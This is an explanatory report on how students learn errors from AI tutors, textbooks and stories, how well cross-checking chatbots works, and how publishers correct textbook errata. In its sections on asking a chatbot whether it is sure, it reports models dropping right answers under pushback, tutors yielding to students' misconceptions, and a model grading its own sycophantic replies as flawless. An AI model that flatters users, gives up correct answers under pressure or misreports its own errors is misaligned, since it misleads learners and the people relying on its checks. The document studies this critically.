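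A more basic limitation is that current tutors err far less often than this. Even GPT-4 got only 7% of its feedback messages wrong in the Munich statistics exam. Feedback that is always wrong gives learners repeated evidence that they shouldn't trust it, while a tutor that errs once in a hundred messages gives them almost none. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rare errors are harmless. Nagashima and colleagues still cite it to support the view that errors are not inherently harmful and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them.

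### Arithmetic mistakes and mistaken methods

A second set of experiments used new questions for the final test. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, had people practise high-school mathematics problems with different kinds of help and then answer similar questions without help. In the first experiment, the 1,200 participants learned more from a language model's explanations than from seeing only the correct answer. The benefit was largest for those who tried each problem before reading the explanation.

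In the second experiment, some of the explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these flawed explanations learned less than those who read correct ones but more than those who saw only the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that some types of error may do less damage than people had thought.

That seems plausible for arithmetic. A chatbot might solve 3x + 5 = 20 by subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 3, but then give 15 ÷ 3 as 4. A student who follows the same steps on the next equation and divides correctly will still get it right. But if the chatbot divides the 3x and the 20 by 3 and leaves the 5 alone, a student who learns this method will get nearly every similar equation wrong. The errors that Kumar and colleagues describe are of the milder kind, so their result shouldn't reassure anyone about an explanation that teaches a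 false method.

The result is also less reassuring when correct explanations barely help, because errors then have little benefit to remove. For example, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for problems such as fencing a yard with a gate. Neither a prewritten explanation nor one that a language model tailored to the learner's mistake reliably helped more than seeing only the correct answer.

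An AI tutor that asked questions until learners corrected the mistake themselves did help. Learners resolved 64% of their errors this way. On test questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations, though the session took nearly twice as long. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding about trying a problem first.

### Copying answers, right or wrong

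Many students don't try the problem first. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, for mathematics practice. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a control group used only resources such as the textbook and notes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on an exam without AI.

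GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and most of its users asked for the answer and copied it. The students may have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods or because copying had replaced practice. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a simulated version of the experiment, lists both possibilities.

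GPT Tutor eliminated the loss, but comparing the groups can't show whether fewer errors or less copying was responsible. GPT Tutor's instructions contained the solution to each problem, which made mistakes less likely, and it was also designed not to give away the answer, which left students less to copy. A third chatbot that freely gave out correct answers would have helped separate the two effects. If its users had also done 17% worse on the exam, the errors would not have been the cause.

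Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, came close to testing this. They taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory, and gave two-thirds of them access to OpenAI's GPT-4o until the exam. GPT-4o was nearly always right on the Python assignment, but students who mainly copied its answers still gained little over the control group. Students who copy can therefore gain little even from an accurate chatbot, and errors probably did not cause at least some of the loss in Bastani's experiment.

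In the game theory assignment, GPT-4o was accurate on the easy problems but much less so on the medium and hard ones. Students often corrected its mistakes on easy problems, usually after it had also given a correct answer, but they did so much less often on the harder problems. One student changed a right answer to a wrong one on the chatbot's advice.

Of the 158 game theory students with access to GPT-4o, 24 mainly found and corrected its errors, and students who did this tended to score higher on the exam. This doesn't show that the errors taught them anything, because students with more prior knowledge were more likely to engage critically with the chatbot and might have done well anyway. Yi and colleagues also tried the assignment on newer models, which made fewer mistakes on the harder game theory problems, so students today should see fewer of these errors.

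### Worked examples that contain deliberate mistakes

Teachers sometimes use wrong solutions on purpose. A teacher might show students the sum 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, tell them it is wrong, and have them explain why. The mistake is adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. Defenders of chatbots could cite this practice as proof that errors can be good for learning.

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared wrong examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem solving. On average, students who studied wrong examples scored slightly higher, by 0.136 standard deviations, which is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Students learned more when the materials explained the error or asked them to explain it than when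 they did neither.

Correct examples may be a better choice for most lessons. Another meta-analysis, of worked examples in mathematics, found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations and a particular advantage for correct examples, according to Learning and the Brain, a site that covers research for teachers. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because many of the students in the first analysis were compared with others who had studied correct examples. Neither result supports adding mistakes to a lesson without explaining them.

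Some experiments find no benefit from giving students wrong examples to correct. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* reports on undergraduates who practised fractions with a computer tutor, either with or without such examples. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises a review of 40 studies, which found that the benefit depended on the prompts and feedback students received, how much they already knew and the complexity of the task.

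A student who sees 2/5 labelled as wrong can look for the false step and learn which method to avoid as well as which to use. If the same sum appears unlabelled in a chatbot's explanation or a textbook, the student has no reason to look for a mistake and may learn to add fractions that way.

Research on people's own mistakes suggests the same. Metcalfe et al. (2024) note that making an error usually improves memory for the right answer, provided that someone then supplies it. Zhang and Fiorella's *An integrated model of learning from errors* divides the process into two phases. Making the error brings related knowledge to mind, and detecting and correcting it leads the learner to work out what went wrong. A student who never discovers that a chatbot was wrong misses the second phase.

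*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, cites a 2023 study by Li and others, which found that feedback that marks a wrong answer as right harms students, and that they find this kind of error harder to detect. Such feedback confirms what the student already believes, so they have no reason to doubt it.

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users will often make this error. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a complex problem with a chatbot that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. Users relied on unhelpful answers in 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the correcting one, and only users of the correcting one improved significantly at the task. Most people (71%) did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots equally helpful. The experiment measured how well people did with the chatbot's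 help, so we don't know how many of the misconceptions they kept.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced users that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. An incorrect explanation is therefore more dangerous to a student when it is convincing, even though the same quality makes correct explanations useful.

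### False facts in stories

Most of the evidence on whether people learn errors from print comes from studies using fiction. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false, and then take a general knowledge test. A typical false claim in this kind of research is that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers gave more correct answers after reading true claims and more wrong answers after reading false ones. Rereading the stories strengthened both effects.

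Some of the effect lasted at least a week. It was strongest for facts that had also come up in the first test, which suggests that a quiz can strengthen an error if nobody corrects the answers. Readers knew they were using information from the stories. But reading a false statement also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when people who hadn't read the story almost never gave that answer. A student who thinks they have always known something is unlikely to check where it came from.

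Knowing the right answer did not protect people from picking up errors in what they read. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, first asked people general knowledge questions, such as who invented the light bulb. Two weeks later, the same people read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented it. On a later test, some gave the story's answer to questions they had previously got right, including ones they had answered with the highest confidence. The errors had as large an effect on facts people had known as on facts they hadn't.

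This finding is more pessimistic than some related research. Schwee reports in *Reading, Inaccurate Information, and Learning in the Age of AI*, a review for course designers, that readers repeat more errors on hard questions than on easy ones. Such studies usually classify a question as easy if most people in the population can answer it, whereas Fazio and colleagues tested more directly whether knowledge protects a reader by checking what each participant knew. Even with an equal effect, people who knew a fact beforehand could still have answered correctly more often than those who didn't.

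Knowledge may protect students better against errors if they studied it recently. In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, some participants studied the correct answers a few minutes before reading a misleading story, and others did so a week before. Recent study protected participants from learning the story's errors, but recalling the answers did not. A student who has just read the correct account in a textbook may therefore be less likely to learn an unreliable chatbot's errors than a student who learned the correct account last term.

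Readers also absorb broader claims that they have good reason to reject. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 undergraduates a 19-page story whose characters discussed topics such as whether seat belts save lives and whether mental illness is contagious. Other students from the same university had earlier identified the true version of these claims about 92% of the time. After reading the story and spending seven and a half minutes on puzzles, participants judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They made twice as many mistakes about claims that the story had presented inaccurately as about claims it had presented accurately.

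### What stops readers from repeating errors

Simple remedies have mostly failed. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, which made no difference. They then used easier stories, written for 11- and 12-year-olds, to leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes, but that didn't help either.

In Fazio and Marsh's *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* (2008), people who saw the stories more slowly later repeated more of the errors. This counts against the idea that people learned something from wrong mathematics feedback because they spent longer on it. Extra time probably helps if a learner uses it to work out whether the feedback makes sense, but someone reading a story may spend it becoming more familiar with the false statement.

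Readers repeated fewer errors when they had to mark whether each sentence contained one. However, Dreyer (2013), summarising Marsh and Fazio's experiments, notes that readers later repeated 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. A calculation that treats every noticed error as harmless is therefore slightly too optimistic. Rapp and colleagues' participants also made substantially fewer mistakes when they corrected the errors as they read.

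It's unclear how far these results apply to textbooks. People expect fiction to contain invented things, so they might be less willing to believe it, but they may also not bother to check the facts in a story they are reading for its plot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why We Fall Prey to Misinformation* quotes Rapp's finding that people are more likely to use false information from a credible source than from an unreliable one. If so, the same error could do more harm in a textbook, or in a chatbot that students trust, than in a short story.

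### Whether the medium or the type of error matters more

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't really contradict each other.

| Experiment | Source | Errors | Final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinbach and colleagues | AI feedback on mathematics | In half or all of the messages, unmarked | Same questions as before | Significant gain when all feedback was wrong, but not when half was |
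| Kumar and colleagues | AI explanations of mathematics | Wrong arithmetic and final answers | New, similar questions | Better than the answer alone, worse than correct explanations |
| Alemdag and colleagues | Worked examples in 42 papers | Deliberate, with or without an explanation | Varied | Small benefit, larger when students explained the error or read an explanation |
| Marsh and colleagues | Short stories | False facts, unmarked | After a short delay and after a week | More false answers |
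| Fazio and colleagues | Short stories | False facts that many readers could have caught | General knowledge questions | More false answers, even on facts people had known |
| Rapp and colleagues | A long story | False claims about everyday life | After about eight minutes | Twice as many mistakes |

All of the AI experiments in the table used mathematics, while all of the stories contained facts or general claims, so the table doesn't show that errors in AI output are harmless and errors in print are not. In mathematics, a learner can sometimes see that a step doesn't follow or that an answer doesn't fit the problem, but nothing in the sentence "Franklin invented the light bulb" reveals that it is false.

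Other evidence makes the medium an even less likely explanation. The statistics chatbot with planted errors did learners considerable harm, at least during practice, while mistakes in conventional worked examples can help students who know about them. The effect depends on the error and on whether the learner finds out about it.

The medium could still matter indirectly. If students are less likely to question an error because a chatbot made it, as the Polish experiment on health information suggests, they will learn more of those errors.

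The lack of delayed tests is a particular weakness of the AI studies. Someone who leaves a lesson confused may work it out at home, and someone who passes an immediate test may have learned a false rule that causes mistakes only later. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), one of the few experiments with wrong examples and a delayed test, people learned how a robot should act. Those who had seen wrong examples improved between the first test and the delayed one, while the control group got worse. The experiment had only about 30 participants, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

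For now, the errors most likely to do lasting harm are plausible ones that a student will use again and that nothing in the course exposes. Errors that confirm a misconception the student already has are especially risky. An arithmetic slip rarely fits this description, whether it comes from a chatbot or a textbook. The wrong definition of statistical significance in 25 psychology textbooks fits it fully, and a student who learned the same definition from a chatbot would be no better off.

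## Cross-checking and testing what an AI says

The reply to people who worry about AI hallucinations relies on learners being able to catch a plausible error by checking the claim elsewhere. How well this works depends on whether the second source makes the same mistakes as the first.

### What agreement between two sources proves

Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 5% of claims, and the website a student checks it against is also wrong on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of claims. If the website repeats 60% of the chatbot's errors, both are wrong on 3%.

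| Per 1,000 claims | Independent errors | Website repeats 60% of the chatbot's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources right | 902.5 | 930 |
| Only one source wrong | 95 | 40 |
| Both sources wrong | 2.5 | 30 |

A student who believes only what both sources agree on would accept at most two or three errors per 1,000 claims if the errors are independent, but 30 if the website repeats most of them. The sources that share errors also contradict each other less than half as often, so they look more reliable even though comparing them catches fewer errors. When two sources disagree, the student still has to work out which is right.

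Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

> both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The 60% example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. When Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25. At that correlation, two chatbots that are each wrong on 5% of claims would both be wrong on about 1.4% of them. The second chatbot would therefore expose roughly 70% of the first one's errors. That is useful, but an independent source with the same error rate would expose 95%.

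### Asking another chatbot

The most accurate chatbots may share more of their errors than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and their errors were again correlated.

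On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. (The 60% is not the same quantity as the 60% in the example above. It leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, and those are the questions on which a second opinion helps.)

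Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. According to the published regression for the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so about 74% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because two good models that both gave the right answer would both count as wrong. Another possible explanation is that better models make fewer random slips, so the errors that remain come from misconceptions in the text they all learn from.

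Cross-checking with a chatbot from a different company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal signals to judge whether statements were true, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the share rose slightly when the signals were read another way.

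Taking the most common answer from many chatbots can be less accurate than asking one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a student polling them would not know which one to believe.

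Chatbots can agree on what a pupil has misunderstood and still be wrong, so a teacher who gets the same diagnosis from three of them could easily trust it too much. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed pupils' misunderstandings in mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78 but with human experts at only 0.52 to 0.60.

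Getting the same answer by asking the same chatbot again is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and concluded that a model can agree with itself because of a bias or a memorised shortcut. This is consistent with the results on the physics questions where GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

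An easy improvement is to ask about the opposite claim in a separate chat. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". When both models accepted a false statement, they also both accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test. A student who asked both questions would have noticed the contradiction. But if a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent and the second question does not reveal the error.

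### Books that copy one another

Books are not independent of one another either. In his essay "The Case of the Creeping Fox Terrier Clone", the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould looked into why dozens of books described *Hyracotherium*, an early relative of the horse, as the size of a fox terrier. Gould did not know how big a fox terrier was, and neither did anyone he asked. He suspected that most of the books' authors didn't know either and had copied the comparison from earlier books. The earliest use he found was in a 1904 magazine article by the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn.

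The blog post *Myths, Mammals and Extinctions* (Skeptophilia, 2019) gives a slightly different origin, a remark by O. C. Marsh that the animal was the size of a fox. It also explains that the copying matters because a fox terrier weighs at most about 20 pounds (9 kg), while *Hyracotherium* weighed closer to 60 (27 kg).

A student who found the fox terrier comparison in ten textbooks would have ten copies of one observation. A chatbot trained on those textbooks would probably repeat it, unless it had also learned from Gould's essay. The wrong definition of statistical significance that appears in psychology textbooks may also have spread by copying. An independent check requires going back to the evidence, which for the fox terrier comparison means estimating the extinct animal's weight from its fossils. Students can rarely do that, but they can often find the original document or data behind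 a claim instead of another summary of it.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

Finding a second source takes effort, so many students question the chatbot instead. To test how models respond, Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four of them 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right. The table shows results for the three stronger models.

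| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 lost, 7 corrected) | 166 (14 lost, 11 corrected) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 lost, 6 corrected) | 114 (30 lost, 11 corrected) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 lost, 10 corrected) | 49 (93 lost, 11 corrected) |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers after a mild question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71% of its own after a flat contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all of its right answers in both cases. A student could not have predicted these differences from the models' initial accuracy, which was almost the same for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

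In another study, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on questions about subjects such as health, law and history, and GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of its replies. It most likely held firmer here because these questions were much easier. The models' first answers to the factual questions were right about 96% of the time, while GPT-5.2 got a third of the mathematics questions wrong.

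Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, support this explanation with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed conversations with and without a challenge and measured how much more often the model changed its answer when challenged. On moral questions, a challenge changed most models' answers far more often when those answers already varied between attempts, though Claude Opus 5 hardly changed at all. If the same is true of facts, a challenge is most likely to make a model abandon a right answer on the topics where it is least reliable and where a student most needs a useful reply.

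The wording of a user's challenge also affects how often a chatbot changes its answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when there was no challenge, but only 5 points more often after a mild objection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points after the opposite opinion and 22 after a mild objection. A student who has seen a chatbot keep its answer once therefore can't assume that it will do so when they phrase their doubt differently.

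A chatbot's apology is a poor sign that it has changed its answer. Alnasser and colleagues found an explicit apology in a third of all replies, but in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. A student who skims such a reply may wrongly think that the chatbot has corrected a mistake.

Still, a challenge can also repair a wrong answer, and Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out when it does more good than harm:

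> a challenge raises accuracy if: first-answer accuracy < c ÷ (c + k)

Here c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a challenge, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. Lee tested small, openly available models on multiple-choice questions. One of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which gives a threshold of 76%. It was right 66% of the time at first, below the threshold, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

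If the same model had been right 95% of the time, with the same c and k, a challenge would have lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, because it would have had many more right answers to abandon. Routinely asking "Are you sure?" can therefore make a weak chatbot more accurate and a strong one less accurate, unless the strong one also abandons fewer right answers. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned only about 1% of its right answers when asked this.

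Lee also found that Qwen3-4B corrected fewer of its mistakes when its replies had to be short. With a limit of 96 tokens (about 70 words), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers. A student challenging an answer should therefore ask for the full working and read it, instead of asking for a yes or no.

Working through a problem again is less useful for facts that the model doesn't know. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested 81 trivia questions that another small model had answered wrongly twice. Repeating the question several more times fixed two answers, and starting a new chat fixed none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model accepted it 75% to 95% of the time, but it also gave up many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. Suggesting answers is therefore little help to a student who doesn't already know the right one, because the model may accept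 a wrong suggestion and add an explanation for it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this danger in tutoring. A simulated student stated a misconception and, after the tutor replied, pressed it to agree. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave in about 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave in most often when the student asked not to be told they were wrong (18%), and Claude when the student defended the misconception with advanced jargon (also 18%). When the student claimed that their notes supported them, GPT-5.2 gave in 17% of the time and Claude 15%. A real student who had copied something down incorrectly could easily make that claim in good faith.

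The researchers also used the two models as judges. GPT-5.2 faulted none of its own 2,263 replies, while Claude faulted 14% of them. When the two judges disagreed, human reviewers nearly always found that the tutor had given in. A chatbot asked to check its own work may therefore report no errors even when there are some.

### Testing a claim directly

A test can be a better check than a second opinion because its result doesn't come from the chatbot's training text. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, one computer engineering student described code that looked correct but did not work on a small circuit board. The board's behavior showed whether the code worked, so nobody had to settle the question by reading.

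Running code once is not enough to show that it works, though. Suppose a chatbot writes a function to find the median of a list by sorting the numbers and returning the one in the middle. For the list 3, 1, 2, it correctly returns 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers. A student who tries only the first list will conclude that the code works. To find the error, they have to think of testing a list with an even number of entries, which takes some understanding of medians.

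In algebra, a student can quickly check a chatbot's solution by substituting it into the equation. If the chatbot solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 4, the student can see that this is wrong because 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, not 20. But substitution only tests the solutions the chatbot found. If the chatbot solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x, it gets x = 5. This passes the test, since both sides equal 25, but dividing by x has lost the other solution, x = 0.

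Some claims in science are also easy to test in a classroom. If a chatbot claims that a heavier weight makes a pendulum swing faster, a student can hang one steel nut from a metre of string, time ten swings, and repeat with five nuts. The ten swings should take about 20 seconds each time. The student must keep the middle of the weight at the same height, because nuts that hang lower make the pendulum longer and slow it down. Timing by hand can be off by a few tenths of a second, so this experiment can rule out a large effect but not a tiny one. Many claims, such as those about toxic chemicals or mains electricity, are not safe to test.

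### Claims that are hard to test

Students can't test a historical claim the way they can test code by running it. If a chatbot dates Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* to 1794, nothing about the date looks wrong. The student has to find a record, ideally a scan of the first edition's title page, which gives 1792. A second website is quicker to find, but it may have copied the date from the same source as the chatbot.

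Definitions can be hard to check because some details are conventions. A chatbot might define a prime number as a whole number that is divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition correctly includes 2, 3, 5 and 7 and excludes 4 and 6, but it also includes 1, which mathematicians exclude by convention. A student can't discover that convention by doing arithmetic, so they need to suspect that there is something to look up and have a good textbook to consult.

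An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. A chatbot might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in the top and bottom, leaving 1/4. A calculator confirms that both fractions equal 0.25, so the usual check makes the false method look sound. A student can still find the error by trying the method on another fraction. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2.

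A student can test some explanations by asking what else would follow if they were true. This is a good habit, but it takes more skill than checking an answer and doesn't work for every subject. For example, an explanation of why an empire collapsed rarely leads to a prediction that a student can check during a lesson.

### How many students check

Surveys give very different figures for how often students check AI output. In the largest recent one of university students, the polling firm Opinium surveyed 1,000 students in Great Britain in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). According to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, 85% of the students who used AI had found problems with its output. The most common were factual errors (37%) and invented material, such as made-up sources or statistics (31%).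 Yet fewer than half said they regularly checked the output.

Education Week's *The Real Lesson from Students*, a sponsored article, gives a much more favorable picture, reporting that 79% of students always or frequently validate information. That figure seems to cover information in general, and people may be more careful with an unfamiliar website than with a chatbot they use every day. In the security company F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey April 2026*, about 90% of users said they were fully or mostly responsible for checking a chatbot's answers, but only 30% said they checked regularly, and 36% rarely or never did. People will therefore look much more careful in a survey about whether checking is important than in one about how often they do it.

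Even the lower figures are self-reported, and none of these surveys compared the answers with records of what students did. The closest evidence to such a record comes from the online statistics course, where learners reported only about 15% of the chatbot's errors despite having a textbook and web search available. That figure doesn't measure how often students check, because a student can check regularly and still miss most errors. But it is a good reason not to treat a survey answer such as "I regularly check" as a detection rate.

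*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 how they identify hallucinations, and sorted the 96 useful comments by method. Fewer than half of the comments (46%) described any kind of verification. The rest described judging the answer by how it looked, for example whether it seemed illogical, too general or too long, or lacked sources. Students who judge answers this way will notice clumsy errors but miss fluent ones.

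Of the comments that described verification, 70% involved a check outside the model, such as consulting lecture slides or a book, or running the code. The other 30% involved asking the same model to answer again, give its sources or say how confident it was. Some students also believed that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, so asking it where an answer came from must seem sensible to them. These were engineering students close to graduating, so younger students and those in other subjects may well know less about how a model works.

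Younger students often use AI to check their own work. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 25% said they sometimes got an answer and used it as it was, 35% said they fixed or improved an answer based on what they knew, and 43% said they used AI to check an answer they had already finished. If the chatbot wrongly marks a right answer as wrong, these last students may change it to a wrong one.

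### Whether teachers and training can help

Teachers can catch some errors before pupils see them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025), in *Don't Forget the Teachers*, interviewed 23 educators and staff from six education technology companies between November 2023 and February 2024. The companies focused on technical problems such as hallucinations and biased content. Educators felt they could handle these problems through their teaching better than other possible harms, and they worried more that AI would inhibit learning or add to their workload.

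Their confidence is plausible for a worksheet or quiz, which a teacher who knows the subject can read in advance. It is much less plausible for live chat, which half of the six companies' products offered, because each pupil gets different messages and the teacher can't read them first. The educators felt equipped to handle errors, but that doesn't show they would find them. They were also not a representative sample, and most already had a positive opinion of language models.

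Schools could also teach students to check what a chatbot tells them. Some already teach lateral reading, a fact-checkers' habit of leaving a web page to see what other sites say about it and who is behind it. This should work well for a source that a chatbot cites, but less well for an answer without sources, which has no publisher to investigate. It also wouldn't ensure that the other sites are independent of one another. We don't have a reliable estimate of how many more chatbot errors students would catch after such lessons, so it would be premature for a school to rely on the lessons as its main protection.

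For now, many students get no such teaching. Only 26% of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate. More of them (44%) had heard about when they were allowed to use AI.

### What checking costs

Checking takes time, and saving time is a large part of why students use chatbots. Suppose checking a claim takes two minutes and always works. If 4.5% of claims are wrong, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5 thinking in ordinary use, a student who checks everything will find an error about every 22 claims, or every 44 minutes. At the 0.8% later reported for GPT-5.2, the student would find one about every 125 claims, or every four hours or so.

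A response with eight claims would take 16 minutes to check in full. If the chatbot had saved the student ten minutes of reading, reading the textbook would have been quicker. Some of the checking time is still useful, because the student also learns from the pages they consult. But few people will spend four hours looking for one mistake, and it would be unfair to call them lazy for that.

Checking selectively makes much more sense than checking everything. Running the median function on a second list takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even if the code is nearly always right. A nursing student should look up a dose even if only one in a thousand is wrong. An idea that the next month of lessons will build on is also worth checking. But a beginner may not know which ideas those are, so a teacher may help more by pointing them out than by warning students to check everything.

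## How errors are corrected once they are in use

When a student discovers that a claim is false, how much other learners benefit depends on whom the student can tell, how long a correction takes and how many people it reaches. Textbook publishers often correct errors slowly, but some do it publicly. Chatbot companies can change a model for all its users at once, but they publish much less about which errors they fix.

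### From a reader's report to a corrected book

OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, lets any reader report an error online. According to OpenStax's *What happens after I submit an errata request?*, the report appears on a public list for that book and subject experts review it. Staff then make approved changes to the online version, and for most titles they issue a corrected PDF in the summer.

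OpenStax's *When do you publish revisions?* states that corrections for errors reported from March to October generally appear in the online book for the spring semester, and those for errors reported from November to February appear for the autumn. A reader who reports an error in early March could therefore wait about ten months, and one who reports it in late October only two or three. Print corrections take longer because the printer sells its existing stock first, according to OpenStax's *How do I know I am using the most up-to-date print version*.

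OpenStax's *Calculus Volume 1 Release Notes 2020* (2020) lists dozens of readers' reports and what OpenStax did about each. Many concern small slips, some of which would have wasted a lot of students' time. In one case, the book's solution wrongly gave 21/25, and a reader who had tried the problem in several ways and kept getting 9/25 felt "beyond lost".

Another reader noticed that the rule for differentiating an inverse function lacked a prime mark, the symbol for a derivative. The reader tested the printed rule on eˣ and ln x and found that it wrongly made ln x equal to 1/x. OpenStax classed this as a typo, though a student who memorised the rule as printed would have got every such problem wrong.

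Corrections can be incomplete. After OpenStax corrected the coordinates of a point that did not lie on its ellipse, a reader had to report that the solution still had the old ones. Reviewers also rejected a few reports. In one case they decided that the reader was mistaken but found a different error on the same page.

The release notes don't include the dates of the reports, so we can't calculate how long each correction took. Mavs Open Press' *Errata and Versioning History*, a log for another open textbook, includes report dates. Of two typos reported on 20 May 2020, the press fixed one the next day and the other in July. Downloaded copies kept both typos until the next full version.

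### A Texas curriculum with 4,200 changes

Corrections cost much more once schools have printed copies. In November 2024 the Texas State Board of Education approved Bluebonnet Learning, a reading and mathematics curriculum that the state's education agency had developed. Teachers and officials caught hundreds of errors after schools started using it, according to WTOP's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum* (2026).

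In January 2026, the agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 changes. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that 547 of them replaced images with licensing problems and that others fixed typos and page numbers. Teachers had also complained of missing pages and wrong answer keys. The board postponed its vote, and the uncorrected materials stayed in use. Districts with about 400,000 students were using at least some of the reading lessons.

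The board approved the changes on 25 February. The agency then had 30 days to update the online version before it began replacing the printed books. An agency spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that some of the 4,200 changes were improvements teachers had suggested, so the figure is not a count of errors. Four other publishers requested a total of 16 corrections around the same time. Their books may be far more accurate, or fewer people may have looked for mistakes in them.

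The Texas Tribune later reported that printing and shipping new copies and disposing of the old ones will cost up to $8.4 million, or just under $5 per student in the affected schools. Most of that pays for replacing books, so the cost might have been nearly as high even with only a few hundred errors. This gives any publisher a reason to hold corrections until the next printing, even when teachers need a correct answer key sooner.

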